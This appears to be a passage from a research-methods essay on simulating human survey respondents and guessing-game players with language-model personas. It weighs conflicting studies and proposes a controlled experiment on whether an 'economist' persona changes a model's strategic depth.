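Even an unbiased profile can help only if its facts are related to the behaviour it is meant to predict. In tasks where people label or judge texts, Hu and Collier (2024) found that facts about the people usually explained less than 10% of the variance in their answers, according to the summary in *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2026). If guesses in a game have a standard deviation of 20 points, facts that explain 10% of the variance reduce the uncertainty about one person's guess only to 20 × √0.9, or about 19 points. The 10% figure describes people, so a model that plays such personas very differently from one another probably exaggerates the effect of these facts.

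Fröhling and colleagues then asked when personas help, using four surveys from the United States and Germany and six open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. They picked the questions on which people's answers varied most and least, and gave each persona five facts about a real respondent. On average, personas brought the simulated answers closer to the human distribution, and they worked best on the questions with the most varied answers. Models without personas did best on the questions with the least varied answers, probably because they tend to repeat the majority answer.

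Picking the five facts that correlated most strongly with the answer in the survey data also worked better than letting the model choose. Fröhling and colleagues did not test five facts chosen at random, so some of the improvement may come just from giving each agent a different prompt.

In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, that personas do best on questions with little variation. They built personas of Dutch panel members from data collected before 2023 and compared the personas' answers with the same people's later answers. These results are for GPT-5.4 on the panel's regular questions about topics such as health, work and politics.

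| Information about the person | Exact matches | Distance from the human distribution |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8% | 0.530 |
| 34 background facts | 50.7% | 0.375 |
| Facts, summary and related earlier answers | 53.1% | 0.306 |

The personas made the simulated population much more realistic but predicted individuals only slightly better. This distinction makes the two studies easier to reconcile. If 95% of people answer yes to a question, an agent that always answers yes is right 95% of the time, so an agent with a persona can be very accurate even though the persona adds little. If people are evenly split, the agent that always answers yes is right half the time, and a persona can help a lot while still making many mistakes.

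First guesses in the guessing game vary widely between people, so a persona could help, but only if the facts in it are related to how people play. For adults' ages, at least, there is little sign of that.

### Exploration or evidence about people

Researchers disagree about what such imperfect simulations are good for. Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) defend their use in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*. They concede that simulated people are too uniform, citing Gao and colleagues' results from the money request game. They also list biased portrayals of groups, excessive agreeableness, human-looking answers produced by nonhuman processes, and doubtful performance in new settings. They consider all these problems tractable and think simulations are already useful for pilot studies, where finding an interesting possibility can matter more than avoiding a false one.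 Some of their best evidence comes from a test on 70 preregistered experiments, in which GPT-4 predicted 91% of the variation in average effects after an adjustment for measurement error.

In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) accept exploratory uses but object to the common practice of showing that a model matches people in one experiment and then using it to replace people in another. They argue that this is safe only if the model did not see the relevant experiments in training and its errors are unrelated to whatever the researchers are comparing. The second condition is especially hard to meet with personas. If real artists average 30 and real economists 26, while a model gives 32 and 24, the model gets the overall average of 28 right but doubles the gap between the groups.

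A replication of 156 experiments that Hullman and colleagues discuss also raises doubts about using simulations to explore ideas. Models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects found in people, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people. If a researcher screened 100 ideas at those rates and 10 were true, about 8 true ideas and 75 false ones would pass, so still only about one in ten would be true. These are the highest rates reported, and an effect that is not significant in one human study may still exist. But a simulation is a useful filter only if it rejects false ideas more often than true ones. Ranking ideas by the size of the simulated effect may work better than keeping every idea with a significant effect.

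For claims about people, Hullman and colleagues recommend combining simulated answers with some human ones. One method, prediction-powered inference, estimates an average as

*H* − λ × (*M* − *L*),

where *H* is the average of the human answers, *M* is the model's average prediction for those same people, *L* is its average prediction for a much larger group, and λ sets how much weight the predictions get. Suppose 100 people guess 36 on average, and the model predicts 30 for them and 31 for 10,000 others. With λ = 1, the estimate is 36 − (30 − 31) = 37. The model's error of six points cancels out because it affects both of its averages. If the predictions are poor, λ shrinks towards zero and the human data alone decide.

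Simulated decisions have so far only slightly reduced the need for human participants. In one application, adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones helped at most as much as recruiting 1,275 more people. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) argues that researchers should limit their claims to what a simulation can support, because simulated populations tend to behave like one average person.

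The two sides are closer than their titles suggest, since Anthis and colleagues also recommend only cautious exploratory use for now. The case for validation against human data is much stronger for claims about people than for claims about models, because a model's errors can differ between personas and only human data can reveal that. A well-designed experiment without human participants can show whether GPT-5 Nano plays differently when given an economist persona.

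### A test of whether "economist" changes strategic depth

Such an experiment could use a disguised version of the guessing game. Fifteen members of a rowing club each write down a number from 0 to 200, and the member closest to 12 plus 70% of the average wins a prize. The equilibrium is 40, because 12 + 0.7 × 40 = 40. A player who starts from the middle of the range, 100, and takes k steps names

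40 + 60 × 0.7^k,

which gives 82, 69.4, 60.6 and 54.4 for one to four steps. The familiar two-thirds game would run alongside it. Each control in the design rules out a different explanation for a lower number from the economist.

| Control | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|
| No persona | The comparison character plays worse than the model normally does |
| Irrelevant profile of equal length | Any added text lowers the number |
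| Same biography with another job | The degree or tone of the biography matters, and economics does not |
| Ten wordings | One phrase happens to have this effect |
| Disguised game | The label only helps the model recall a famous answer |
| Separate question about the others | Only the expectation about other players has changed |
| Six models | One model has a quirk |
| Correction for multiple tests | One of many comparisons came out by luck |

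A person, not a model, should write the biography, and the only change to it should be replacing "economist" with a word such as "geographer", which implies a similar education. The irrelevant profile could describe someone's flat and breakfast. This control is useful because Fröhling and colleagues report that the irrelevant details in *Principled Personas* lowered performance by up to 30 percentage points. The game instructions must be identical in all four conditions, including any request to think step by step, and the baseline must not hint at game theory.

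Spreading the same number of runs over several wordings gives a much more precise answer. Suppose that rewording changes the gap between economist and geographer with a standard deviation of 0.3 steps, and that 200 runs per profile leave a chance error of 0.06. With all 200 runs on one wording, the total error is √(0.3² + 0.06²), or 0.31 steps. With 20 runs on each of ten wordings, it is √(0.3²/10 + 0.06²), or 0.11. The wordings should include at least one in interview format, since Lutz and colleagues found that format mattered more than phrasing.

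The experimenter measures beliefs by asking the agent what average it expects, in a separate conversation with the same profile, because asking just before the choice could prompt the agent to think about the other players. The agent's explanations are a poor substitute because a model's written reasoning can omit things that affected its answer, as Hullman and colleagues point out.

A third version of the game fixes the player's belief about the other members by saying that they take exactly three steps from 100. The best reply is then four steps, or 54.4. With four profiles, ten wordings, 20 runs, three versions and six models, the experiment needs 14,400 choices, plus 9,600 predictions for the two versions that leave the others' reasoning open. Cost is unlikely to be an obstacle with small models, since Liu and colleagues paid between $0.20 and $10.37 per combination of model and design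 to run all 6,588 simulated participants.

The experimenter should name the main comparison beforehand, for instance economist against geographer in the disguised game. Testing it on six models without a correction would give a 26% chance (1 − 0.95⁶) of at least one false positive. The Bonferroni correction, which none of the demographic effects in *LLM Strategic Reasoning* survived, lowers the threshold for each test from 5% to 0.83%. Each wording should count as one observation, because 20 runs of the same prompt share whatever is peculiar to it. With ten wordings and the errors assumed above, the gap for a model would have to reach about 0.4 steps to be significant. Ten wordings are therefore enough to detect an effect as large as the education gap in Qwen2-72B, but reliably detecting one as small as Mixtral's would take more.

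Suppose the economist names 69.4 in the disguised game and the geographer 82. If they expect averages of 82 and 100, each has given the best reply to its own expectation, since 12 + 0.7 × 82 = 69.4 and 12 + 0.7 × 100 = 82. If both then name 54.4 in the version with fixed beliefs, the agent can reason equally far in either role, and the label has changed only what it expects of others. If the economist names 54.4 there and the geographer still names 82, the label has changed how far the agent reasons, or whether it tries to win at all. Offering a small prize for naming a stated number, with no opponents, would show whether the geographer is trying.
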